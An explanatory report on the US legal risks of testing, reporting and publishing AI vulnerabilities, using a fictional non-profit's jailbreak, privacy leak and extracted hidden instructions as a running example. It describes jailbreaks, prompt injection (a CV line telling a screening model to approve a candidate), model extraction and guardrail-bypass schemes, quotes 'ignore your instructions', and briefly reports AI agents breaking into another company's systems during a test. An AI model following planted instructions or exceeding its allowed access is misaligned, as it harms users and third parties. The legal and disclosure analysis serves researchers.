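# Legal risks of reporting and publishing vulnerabilities in AI systems

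## What an AI vulnerability report is and which steps carry legal risk

An AI vulnerability report describes a way to make an AI system fail and is sent to someone who might act on it. The system may be a chatbot, an image generator or an agent (a program that carries out tasks for a user). The sender is often from outside the company that built the system, such as an academic, a hobbyist or a small charity. Software companies have received vulnerability reports for decades, and most of the vocabulary, etiquette and law comes from that practice.

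Outsiders who send such reports sometimes face lawyers' letters, lawsuits or criminal complaints. More often they lose an account. The prospect alone changes what people do. *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026) cites a US government survey in which 60 percent of researchers said that possible legal action might deter them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. The survey covered software security researchers, so the figure may not apply to people who test AI models. The discussion below covers mostly US law, in general terms, and is not legal advice.

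### The terms

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *flaw*, the broadest term, as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a written or unwritten policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A chatbot that gives a thirteen-year-old a starvation diet has a flaw, even if nobody attacked it. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that someone could exploit to cause harm. For example, a shop's customer-service bot has a vulnerability if anyone can get another customer's order history by phrasing the request in a certain way.

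An *incident* is an event in which harm has already happened, such as a stalker using the shop's bot to find out where a customer lives. Definitions of harm are broad. The OECD's 2024 paper "Defining AI incidents and related terms", which beSpacific quotes, counts breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights as well as injuries and property damage.

A *jailbreak* is an attack in which the user gets a model to produce something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. For example, a user might reword a request so that a chatbot writes a phishing email it had just declined to write. *Prompt injection*, as this report uses the term, is an attack by someone other than the user, who is often the victim. The attacker plants text in material that a model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post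 by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate.

*Model extraction* means recovering a model's behaviour, parameters or hidden instructions by querying it, for example by asking a model a hundred thousand questions and training a copy on the answers. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses slightly different definitions. It limits "model extraction" to details of a model's architecture and parameters, calls the recovery of hidden instructions "prompt extraction", and counts some text that users type themselves as prompt injection. A researcher reporting to a company should therefore describe the finding as well as name it.

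*Red teaming* is testing a system by attacking it to find its flaws. For example, a university group might spend a week trying to get a medical chatbot to recommend unsafe doses. In computer security, a red team traditionally had the owner's authorisation. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to outside testers who may or may not have explicit consent. Much of the law depends on whether the tester had permission, and the term "red teaming" is not evidence of it.

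### An example to follow

Take a fictional non-profit in the United States, Saltmarsh Audit, with four staff and no lawyer. The staff have spent a month red teaming popular chatbots through ordinary customer accounts, and they asked none of the companies for permission. They now hold three findings:

- a jailbreak that works on four companies' models;
- a log of a test session in which a chatbot returned the names and home addresses of two strangers;
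- part of one model's hidden instructions, the text that a developer places ahead of a user's messages to steer the model.

They want the companies to fix what they can and other people who defend such systems to know. Nobody outside the office has heard about it yet.

### Testing, keeping, sending and publishing

Reporting a vulnerability involves at least four legally distinct acts. Saltmarsh has already done the first and is in the middle of the second.

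*Testing* raises questions about how the staff got into the system, what they agreed to when they opened their accounts, and whether they bypassed a technical barrier. A courteous report afterward does not undo what they did. It may even provide proof of it, since a useful report states who ran the test, when, and how.

*Keeping the evidence* is harmless for most transcripts, but possessing some material can itself be a crime. The FLARE-AI paper by Longpre and colleagues singles out child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic, and warns that submitting it as evidence may also be illegal. Saltmarsh's log contains no such material, but it does hold two people's addresses, and the staff may have duties under privacy law for as long as they keep it.

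In the *sending* step, who receives the report matters as much as what it contains. If Saltmarsh sends the log to the chatbot's developer, the addresses go to the company whose product exposed them, but sending it to a shared database discloses them to people who never had them.

*Publishing* a finding makes it available to everyone at once, including people who will misuse it, and cannot be undone. It also makes legal claims about damaged reputations and business secrets more likely. For Saltmarsh, the hidden instructions are the difficult part to publish, because the developer meant to keep them hidden.

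The three findings carry legal risk at different points, and that risk depends little on how clever the attack is. Park and Albert (2024) make the same observation about software in *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, writing that legal risk often attaches to "low-level or mundane details rather than the more innovative aspects" of the work.

Under the custom of *coordinated disclosure*, a researcher reports a flaw to the developer first, gives it time to assess and repair the problem, and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. A *coordinator* can act as an intermediary. Experts at CERT/CC, a well-known coordinator run by Carnegie Mellon University, review AI flaw reports and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. Following the custom helps a researcher look responsible, but neither this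 nor a company's invitation to report bugs gives the researcher immunity. Park and Albert point out that a company with a reporting programme can still take legal action unless it has also offered a *safe harbour*, a commitment not to do so when the research meets stated conditions.

### Who can act, and what they can impose

Liability can be civil or criminal. In a civil case, a private party usually brings the claim, and the court can order the loser to pay money, to do something or to stop doing it. In a criminal case, a government brings the charge, and a conviction can lead to a fine, prison and a criminal record. Civil liability covers more conduct, because many acts that aren't crimes still give someone grounds to sue.

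Breach of contract is a common example. A researcher may have accepted a software licence, a website's terms of service or a non-disclosure agreement that restricts testing or publication. If the researcher breaches it, the other party can claim damages. The contract may set the amount; otherwise, a court bases it on the contract's value. Park and Albert expect the sum to be small for a minor breach of standard terms.

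| Who | How they act | What they can impose |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Account controls, a lawyer's letter, a civil suit, a complaint to the police | Suspension or a ban without going to court; through a court, damages or an order to stop |
| A third party whose data or system the test touched | A civil suit, or a complaint to a regulator | Damages or an order to stop, through a court |
| A prosecutor, federal, state or tribal | A criminal charge | On conviction, a fine, prison and a criminal record |
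| A regulator | An investigation under the particular law it enforces | Depending on that law, orders to change conduct and financial penalties |
| An employer or university | Internal rules, ethics review, the employment contract | A halt to the project, refusal of legal support, discipline or dismissal |

The people who hold the powers listed in the table mostly don't use them. Suing a researcher costs money and makes a company look bad, so Park and Albert expect most companies not to bother, though a few may sue at a loss to deter others. In their experience, companies with mature security teams threaten less because they know that threats discourage future reports, while large organisations with little security expertise are quicker to demand that a researcher stop.

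A company can ban an account without going to court, and for a group that tests commercial models, a ban may do more harm than a small damages award. In the 2024 safe-harbour paper, Longpre and colleagues write that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. They cite one published case and otherwise draw on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so their evidence doesn't show how often this happens. Still, if a developer closed Saltmarsh's accounts, Saltmarsh would have to stop work on that developer's models.

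A developer cannot prosecute a researcher, but it can ask prosecutors to act. In May 2026 a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published unpatched flaws in Windows and code to exploit them. The researcher said an earlier attempt to report the flaws had failed. According to Simpson, Microsoft accused the researcher of enabling criminal activity and invoked its Digital Crimes Unit. After an outcry, Microsoft clarified that it did not intend to pursue people for conducting or publishing security research, but it reserved the right to work with the police where someone breaks the law and harms customers.

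Employers and universities can also block research, even though they are nominally on the researcher's side. Park and Albert warn that their lawyers often prefer to avoid risk altogether, even when the research is common practice and probably legal, and that many of them know little about security work. An academic may therefore lose a project even if no outsider has complained. Saltmarsh has no parent institution, so its staff have more freedom but no institutional legal department to help them.

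### Where rules written for software fit badly

All of this would apply to someone who found a bug in a web browser. AI findings add complications of their own.

Many AI vulnerabilities are not security bugs in the ordinary sense. A chatbot can give dangerous advice without anyone breaking into a computer, and even deliberate manipulation is hard to classify. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, give the example of a person who wears sunglasses in front of a facial recognition camera. The glasses degrade the system's performance, but few people would call this an attack. Many companies' disclosure policies don't cover AI findings. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36 percent had no disclosure policy and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks. Among policies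 that do address AI findings, 90 percent accept reports of model extraction and 71 percent accept prompt injection, but only 27 percent accept jailbreaks.

These exclusions matter legally because a company's promise not to sue usually covers only research within its policy. Saltmarsh's jailbreak is the sort of finding most likely to fall outside it. According to Stanford HAI, a university institute, software security research has voluntary safe harbours, settled disclosure norms and Justice Department safeguards, while leading AI companies' terms prohibit outside safety research. That gap may be narrowing. HackerOne, which connects organisations with security researchers, launched a safe harbour specifically for AI research in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). SecurityBrief UK reported HackerOne's explanation that AI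 testing can produce techniques and outcomes that do not fit existing disclosure approaches.

The second complication is that many AI flaws have no complete fix. Coordinated disclosure relies on the developer repairing a flaw before the researcher publishes it, so that publication does no harm. Musser and colleagues explain that repairing an AI model may require expensive retraining, may worsen its ordinary performance, or may be impossible, and that developers may knowingly leave a vulnerable system online. Prompt injection is the clearest case. Programmers can prevent an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a form field, because a database can keep instructions apart from data. A language model has no such separation and only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. For this reason, David C thinks developers may never fully stop prompt injection.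 OpenAI takes a similar view of its own browser agent, calling prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

Reporting can still help, because developers can often block a particular jailbreak even when they cannot prevent all jailbreaks. But a researcher who waits for a complete fix may wait forever, and one who publishes before then may describe a weakness that still partly works. Models also change often, so a flaw can vanish before the developer has reproduced it. The saved transcript may then be the only proof, which gives researchers a reason to keep such logs even though keeping them is risky.

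Finally, one finding may affect several companies at once. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes a case it handled and lists one of the jailbreaks as affecting eight companies' services, including OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's. CERT/CC notified five vendors on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April. The first five vendors therefore had fifty days' notice and X had seventeen. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had supplied statements and changed their services, but it reproduced only the statement from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which called the finding a "traditional jailbreak attack" and denied that it was an architectural vulnerability.

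People in the field disagree about whether AI vulnerabilities need a separate disclosure process. The experts at the 2022 workshop behind the report by Musser and colleagues thought AI vulnerabilities differed too little from software vulnerabilities to justify one. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argue for one in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, because harm from AI goes well beyond security. The CERT/CC case offers some support for both views, since the existing channel carried a jailbreak to the companies concerned, but at least one of them replied that it was the wrong kind of problem.

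Saltmarsh's jailbreak involves four developers, each with its own terms and each of which could object. Saltmarsh cannot count on one of them to warn the rest, since Longpre and colleagues, in their survey for FLARE-AI, found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. If Saltmarsh warns them all itself, it has to decide how much to tell each company about a weakness in its rivals' products.

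## Check whether the testing broke US anti-hacking law

The main US anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or CFAA. Congress enacted it in 1984 as a narrow statute and has added prohibitions since. Courts apply it to practically any computer connected to the internet, including the servers behind every commercial chatbot.

Saltmarsh's staff used ordinary customer accounts and only typed prompts. Under current case law, they probably did not violate the CFAA, although no court has ruled directly on adversarial prompts. Their legal position would be much worse if they had used someone else's password, continued after a company blocked their access, or disrupted the service for other customers.

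### What the CFAA forbids

According to *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020), two provisions, one on access and the other on damage, cover the most common attacks on AI systems.

The access provision, section 1030(a)(2)(C), applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or who "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information. The first phrase describes an outsider who had no permission, and the second describes an insider, such as a paying customer who goes further than the account allows. Seeing the information probably counts as obtaining it, even if it never leaves the system.

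Good motives are no defence to an access charge. Courts ask whether the access was the person's conscious objective, and they generally don't require intent to harm. A researcher who gets around a login to help the company is therefore liable too (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*).

The damage provision, section 1030(a)(5)(A), applies to anyone who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. Damage means harm to the integrity or availability of data, software or a whole system. Courts generally count even temporary disruption as damage, but not a leak of confidential information. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a construction company alleged that a union's campaign of calls and emails had clogged its systems, and a federal appeals court accepted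 that this would be damage. A tester whose automated prompts slow a chatbot down for other customers could face the same claim.

Two neighbouring provisions cover people who cause damage recklessly or without meaning to. They apply only to access without authorisation, so they mainly affect testers without a valid account.

Violating either main provision is a crime. An access offence can be a misdemeanour or a felony. It is a felony if, for example, the information obtained is worth more than $5,000. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, notes that nobody knows how to value a manipulated model's output, which may be dangerous without being worth anything in the ordinary sense.

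Victims can also sue, but in most cases they must show a loss of at least $5,000, a separate test from the felony threshold. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system, plus revenue lost while the service was down. The Supreme Court has indicated that the loss must come from technological harm, which should exclude embarrassment over bad press. But a company that puts several engineers on an investigation can spend $5,000 quickly. *Shooting the Messenger*, a 2022 article by Riana Pfefferkorn, discusses the problem of treating the cost of fixing a disclosed flaw as a CFAA loss. A report that gives the account name, the dates and the number of prompts sent will at least shorten the investigation.

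### The 2020 analysis, attack by attack

Siva Kumar and colleagues examined whether each of eight classes of attack would violate the CFAA. They assumed a paid image-recognition service and a legitimate customer who can only send queries and read the answers. They modelled the service's terms on Google's, which forbade reverse engineering, disruption, scraping and derivative works.

At the time, federal appeals courts disagreed about what it means to exceed authorised access. Under the *narrow reading*, which applied in New York and California among other places, a user exceeded authorised access only by getting past a technical barrier. Under the *broad reading*, which applied in Massachusetts, Illinois and Texas, an improper purpose was enough, which usually meant breaking a contract or policy.

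| Class of attack | Access offence, narrow reading | Access offence, broad reading | Damage offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: altering a query to get a wrong answer | No | No | No |
| Model inversion: recovering features of the private training data | No | Possible | No |
| Membership inference: finding out whether a record was in the training data | No | Possible | No |
| Model stealing: copying a model by querying it | No | Possible | No |
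| Reprogramming: making a model do a different job | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning: corrupting what a model learns from | No | Possible | Yes |
| Supply chain: tampering with a model before others download it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Software dependencies: exploiting ordinary bugs in the software underneath | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An evasion attack leaves the system intact. For example, researchers added noise to X-rays so that a model classified abnormal scans as normal. They did not bypass any barrier, and the terms of use assumed in this example did not forbid what they did.

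An attacker using model inversion, membership inference or model stealing draws conclusions from answers that the service gives to any customer. In one study of a model used to set drug doses, attackers could recover patients' genetic markers. In another, researchers copied commercial image models with more than 80 percent accuracy for under three dollars each. None of this involves breaking in, but under the broad reading a court might have found that it breached terms against reverse engineering or building a database.

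Reprogramming and poisoning raised the question of whether an attack had damaged the system. Researchers had reprogrammed an image classifier to count squares. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought that the special queries used in such attacks were commands that impaired the system's integrity. Their example of poisoning was Tay, a chatbot that learned from its users and began posting racist messages. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours.

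The last two classes are hacking in the ordinary sense, because the attacker usually breaks through a technical barrier to reach the model or the software it runs on. Neither reading of the law would protect such an attacker.

The table doesn't list jailbreaks. The closest entry is evasion, which is marked "no" throughout, but researchers should not rely on those answers. Siva Kumar and colleagues answered "no" under the broad reading because the terms of service they assumed didn't mention safety filters, whereas leading AI companies' terms now prohibit much outside safety research. In 2020, a jailbreak could have been a federal crime in Texas, where courts followed the broad reading, but lawful in California, where they didn't.

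### Van Buren and the "gates" test

The Supreme Court largely settled the disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police officer, had searched a police database in exchange for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose, and the lower courts held that he had exceeded his authorised access.

The Supreme Court disagreed. It described a "gates-up-or-down" test, in which a person either can or cannot get into a computer system or a particular area of it. If the gate is up, going in for a bad reason is not a CFAA offence. An insider exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from off-limits areas, such as "files, folders, or databases".

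Under this test, breaking a rule about how to use a system does not violate the access provision. But in a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only a technical barrier can close a gate or whether a contract or policy can too. A term that says "do not use the chatbot to write malware" restricts use, but "you may not access the system's hidden instructions" reads more like a closed gate. A company could argue that a user who extracted those instructions accessed something off limits.

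*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) also favours researchers. Academics planned to study discrimination on hiring websites using fictitious accounts, which the sites' terms forbade. A federal trial court in Washington, D.C. found that the plan would not expose them to criminal liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The facts are close to those of AI testing, but the decision does not bind other courts and did not address civil claims by the websites.

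*hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) concerned a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, thought the CFAA probably did not apply, because anyone could view the pages without logging in. This helps people who test a chatbot that is open to everyone. But most commercial models require an account, and hiQ later lost on LinkedIn's contract claim.

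The same appeals court had been much tougher in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). It held that Power Ventures accessed Facebook without authorisation when it kept collecting data, with users' permission, after Facebook had sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its internet addresses. A researcher whose account a company has closed should therefore not open another under a different name. The researcher has at most a contract problem before the ban, but the company can claim unauthorised access if the researcher returns after it.

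### Which entries change

*Van Buren* removes the broad reading as it stood in 2020, so an account holder no longer commits an access offence merely by breaking a rule on use. Not every entry in that column becomes "no", because the ruling leaves open what counts as a separate "area" of an AI model. *Ignore Safety Directions*, which shares three of the 2020 paper's four authors, discusses this question. It does not redo the table, but its reasoning supports the following version for a tester with a valid account.

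| Class of attack | Access offence after *Van Buren* | Damage offence |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Unlikely | No |
| Model inversion, membership inference, model stealing | Unsettled: depends on whether the model or its training data is a separate area | No |
| Reprogramming | Unsettled, no longer a clear yes under the broad reading | Possible if it affects other users |
| Poisoning | Unsettled | Likely if the effect lasts or reaches other users |
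| Supply chain | Yes, if the attacker bypasses a technical barrier | Possible |
| Software dependencies | Yes | Yes |
| Jailbreaks and extraction of hidden instructions (not in the 2020 table) | Unsettled | Unlikely unless the attack disrupts the service |

The entry for reprogramming in the damage column changes for reasons unrelated to *Van Buren*. In 2020 the authors counted repurposing a model as damage in itself. In the later paper they put more weight on whether other people are harmed, for example because the model starts giving them false or biased answers. That fits chatbots better, because a jailbreak that affects only the tester's own conversation leaves the model unchanged for everyone else.

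There is also some doubt that an English sentence is a "command" of the kind Congress had in mind. One court defined the provision's terms as covering something that can be sent to a computer to make it do something, and a prompt easily fits that definition. But a judge suggested a narrower reading in 2008, when the Boston transit authority tried to use the damage provision against three MIT students who planned to give a talk on how to ride the subway for free. On that reading, "information" in the provision means something technical, like the words around it, and a talk to an audience is probably not a transmission of that kind. The case settled before the judge wrote an opinion.

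Albert and colleagues think a researcher could also raise a First Amendment free-speech defence, since punishing someone for typing "ignore your instructions" might restrict protected speech. But they acknowledge that a court could treat a prompt as functional, like computer code, and protect it less. Such defences have had little success in CFAA cases so far.

### Whether a safety filter is a gate

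For most AI testing, the outcome depends on whether a safety filter counts as one of the gates in *Van Buren*. In a 2024 filing in the New York Times's copyright suit, OpenAI said that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts" that broke its terms, but this was not a CFAA claim.

Kilovaty, a law professor, argues that a user who knowingly gets around a model's filter has bypassed a code-based restriction, because the developer wrote the filter's code to determine what the model may produce. On this argument, the output counts as information obtained from a computer, even if the model made it up. The prompt often makes the user's intent obvious, since people don't add a string of meaningless symbols to a request by accident. Kilovaty compares getting around a filter to SQL injection, an older attack on databases that Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of computer crime, considers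 unauthorised and illegal.

Kilovaty acknowledges an objection, also from Kerr, that getting past code should be a crime only if the code is a "real barrier" and not merely a "speed bump". A filter that users can get past by rephrasing a request looks a lot like a speed bump, and it is hard to say how strong a filter must be to count as a barrier.

Albert and colleagues find support for both sides in *Van Buren*. Some passages describe exceeding access as *entering* a forbidden area, and on that wording a person who types into a chat box has not entered anywhere new. They compare this to a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret, which may be wrong but isn't breaking and entering. Other passages refer only to *obtaining* information located in an off-limits area, and on that wording it might not matter that the model supplied the information.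 They conclude that there is a reasonable case for liability, but that narrower readings are also possible.

The narrower reading seems better for jailbreaks. The comparison with SQL injection is weak for the reason David C gave. A successful SQL attack crosses a boundary between instructions and data that the programmer could have enforced, and a language model has no such boundary. A login also separates people who may enter from people who may not, while a safety filter limits what the model will write for every customer. The filter is closer to a restriction on use, which *Van Buren* held was not enough to violate the law.

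The argument is stronger for Saltmarsh's jailbreak than for the hidden instructions. The jailbreak produced text that had never been stored anywhere, so it is hard to say which closed area the staff reached. The hidden instructions are more like an off-limits file, because they are a specific text that the developer wrote and keeps from all users.

The two home addresses could be the most serious of the three or the least, depending on where the chatbot got them. If it repeated something from a public web page, the access claim is weak. If it pulled another customer's record from a connected database, a court could easily find that the staff had reached an off-limits area. Intent would then matter. The staff may not have been looking for personal data, and one accidental disclosure is hard to describe as intentional access. Intent is much easier to show if they saw the first address and ran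 the prompt again to get more. They should stop at the first address and record when they stopped.

### What courts have done so far

The closest thing to a ruling on adversarial prompts comes from lawsuits brought by OpenEvidence, which runs an AI system that answers doctors' medical questions. In 2025 it sued three competitors, accusing them of improperly getting into its system and extracting information. Court papers in these cases use "prompt injection" to describe prompts that the defendants typed themselves.

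None of the suits produced a decision on the merits. The first defendant, Pathway, argued in its 2025 brief that the CFAA does not apply to public websites. OpenEvidence dropped that suit after another defendant, Doximity, bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). OpenEvidence settled with Veracity Health soon afterwards (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025).

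The suit against Doximity went furthest. OpenEvidence alleged that Doximity's executives and employees posed as doctors, misused doctors' identification numbers to log in, and tried to get the chatbot to reveal confidential information. Doximity denied this and countersued. In January 2026, Judge Richard Stearns let both sides' claims go ahead, including the CFAA claim, according to a Taiwanese news report, *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026). The companies settled in October 2026, while they were still exchanging evidence.

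Researchers should not read much into the January decision, because a judge at that stage asks only whether the alleged facts, if true, could support a claim. The alleged impersonation also gave OpenEvidence a conventional argument about unauthorised access that did not depend on the prompts. The case does show that a company can use a CFAA claim about a chatbot to put an opponent through more than a year of litigation, which Doximity could afford but Saltmarsh could not.

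Microsoft has also sued under the CFAA over tools that bypass the safety guardrails of its Azure OpenAI Service. Its proposed amended complaint describes a scheme to produce, among other things, non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group got in with customer credentials it had collected from public sources. Because the accounts belonged to other people, the group lacked authorized access even before it bypassed any guardrails, unlike a researcher with a legitimate account.

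### Testing with agents and planted text

Much red teaming now uses AI agents, which can send thousands of prompts or browse websites without supervision. The question of who "accesses" a computer when an agent acts reached the Ninth Circuit in *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026). Perplexity makes a browser with an AI assistant that can act for users on Amazon's website. Amazon objected, and in March 2026 a trial judge barred the assistant from users' Amazon accounts, finding that it needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

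The appeals court overturned that order on 4 August. It held that the assistant is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The judges worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, and they applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges limited the decision to the facts before them.

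The ruling helps companies that supply testing tools, but it is less clear that it helps the people who run them. If the person who directs an agent is the one who accesses the computer, a researcher cannot blame the agent for going too far. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks how the decision affects users and notes that Amazon can still restrict them through its terms of service.

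Agents also make the recklessness provision more relevant. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) warned that a company could face liability if it deliberately disables an AI system's safety guardrails while leaving the system connected to outside networks. The same risk would apply to a small group. If Saltmarsh tests an agent, the test environment should contain only Saltmarsh's systems and have no access to anyone else's.

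Planting text for a model to read raises the opposite difficulty, because the person who wrote the text may never access the target. Suppose a researcher hides an instruction on a web page and a stranger's AI assistant follows it. Albert and colleagues point out that the stranger accessed the target, and did so unintentionally, which makes the access provision hard to apply to the researcher. They mention a possible answer, that the stranger was merely the researcher's tool, but call this theory novel. Liability for damage is also uncertain, because the stranger arguably sent the harmful command. It is still unwise to leave such text where real people's assistants will find it. A researcher can avoid both the legal question and the harm by planting it on a private page and visiting with a test account.

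### The Justice Department's charging policy

The Justice Department has instructed federal prosecutors since May 2022 not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy takes its definition of such research from the copyright rules on bypassing digital locks. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* explains that the researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability". The researcher must also design the work to avoid harming individuals and the public, and use the results primarily to promote the security or safety of that type of device or service, or of its users.

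The department said at the time that breaking a website's terms of service, such as by creating a fictional account on a hiring site, would not by itself justify federal charges. Federal prosecutors are therefore unlikely to charge an ordinary account holder who tests a chatbot and reports the result.

However, the policy only guides the department's lawyers and gives researchers no right they can enforce in court. The department can change it without Congress, so anyone relying on it should read the current version in the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for prosecutors, before testing begins. The policy also doesn't affect a company's right to sue under the statute, so protection against a lawsuit has to come from the company, through written permission or a safe harbour.

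It is also uncertain how the policy applies to AI safety testing. Someone who makes a customer-service bot reveal another customer's orders has clearly found a security flaw. Someone who shows that a chatbot recommends starvation diets to teenagers, or rates job applicants differently by race, may have found something more harmful that is not a security flaw. The policy mentions safety only in the part about how the researcher uses the results. The part about the purpose of the testing mentions only security. A sympathetic prosecutor could read the two parts together to cover safety testing, but a researcher cannot count on that. Saltmarsh's jailbreak falls somewhere between these cases. It would help to record before the test what misuse the staff are looking for and which users or third parties it could hurt.

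Experts disagree about whether Congress should amend anti-hacking laws, partly because they are answering different questions. Musser and colleagues report that participants in a 2022 workshop saw no need to amend the laws to cover attacks on AI. Albert and colleagues see an urgent need to amend them to protect good-faith researchers. Both views could be right if existing law already covers malicious attackers but gives too little protection to everyone else.

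### State computer-crime laws

Every state has its own computer-crime law, and the Justice Department's policy does not bind state prosecutors. AI researchers are most likely to encounter the California Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), because so many developers have their headquarters in that state. CDAFA allows both prosecutions and civil suits.

Lawyers differ on how far California's law goes beyond the CFAA. Albert and colleagues call the two laws very similar and cite commentary that a plaintiff must prove substantively the same things under each. McCarthy considers the California law broader. Its definition of access includes instructing a computer and causing output from it, which fits prompting a chatbot fairly well. A civil plaintiff also doesn't have to meet the federal $5,000 minimum. The extra breadth made no difference in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, because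 the court found that the state law also focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access. The reasoning that protected the toolmaker in that case would not protect a researcher who typed the prompts.

A tester who is safe under *Van Buren* may therefore still face a claim under state law, and a developer that sues will usually bring both federal and state claims. Before deciding what to send, Saltmarsh should check the law of its own state and of the state where each of the four developers is based. A lawyer or a university legal clinic can do this more reliably if the staff bring a record of which accounts they used, what they typed, and whether any company told them to stop.

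## Read the terms of service and get written permission

Testing can breach a contract even if it isn't hacking. Anyone who opens an account with a commercial AI service accepts its terms, and the largest developers' terms forbid bypassing a model's safeguards, as a jailbreak does. If the four companies in the example use similar terms, Saltmarsh's staff have probably breached all four contracts.

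Researchers who break a developer's terms of service usually lose their accounts rather than face a lawsuit. Written permission from the developer removes most of this risk. It can be a letter about one project or a published safe harbour, but few published safe harbours clearly cover jailbreaks.

### What the terms forbid

The restrictions that most affect AI testing are bans on reverse engineering, bypassing safeguards and building competing models. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* each contain all three bans. The Google terms apply to people who connect their own software to Google's models through an API, which lets one program query another.

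| Ban | OpenAI, effective 1 January 2026 | Anthropic, effective 8 October 2025 | Google, as of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | No attempts to discover "the source code or underlying components" | No reverse engineering or reducing the service to "human-readable form" | No attempts to "reverse engineer, extract or replicate any component" |
| Bypassing safeguards | Users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" | No "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures" | No attempts to bypass the safety features that block harmful content |
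| Competing models | No using output to develop them | No using the service to develop or train them | No using the service to develop them |

The ban on bypassing safeguards covers most red teaming. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's list of prohibited uses has an exception for research. Under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google may choose to make exceptions for educational or scientific purposes, so a researcher can't rely on one without asking.

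The ban on reverse engineering might cover Saltmarsh's copy of the hidden instructions, because a developer could call those instructions an underlying component of its service. Saltmarsh could reply that asking a chatbot questions is not reverse engineering in any ordinary sense. Model extraction is a clearer case, because OpenAI's *Business Terms* prohibit "model extraction or stealing attacks". A researcher who trains a copy of a model to prove that extraction works may also break the ban on competing models, even if the copy never leaves the laboratory.

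Anthropic's consumer terms also prohibit automated access without an API key or explicit permission, and OpenAI's prohibit automatically extracting output. Someone who uses a script to run ten thousand prompts through the ordinary chat website therefore breaks a rule that an API customer might not. API customers sign a different contract, which they should also read. As of June 2025, OpenAI's agreement for business customers also prohibited bypassing safety mitigations.

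Anthropic's terms also contain a much vaguer ban on conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it to detriment, "including reputational harms". Read literally, this could cover a researcher who publishes an embarrassing flaw. Enforcing the clause that way would be awkward for Anthropic because its disclosure policy supports researchers' right to publish, but a researcher with written permission wouldn't have to rely on the company choosing not to enforce it.

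### What a breach can cost

A company can ban researchers before they have reported anything. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, and it counts attempts to get around safety protections as a sign of misuse. OpenAI may suspend or delete an account if it determines that the user broke its terms or that the use could cause harm to anyone. Anthropic reserves the right to suspend access at any time without notice. OpenAI and Anthropic both have an appeals process.

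If a developer closes an account by mistake, the user can recover very little money. OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or the amount the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's limit is the same, except that it counts six months of payments. Saltmarsh should save its own records before it contacts any of the four developers, because it may lose its chat history if its account is closed.

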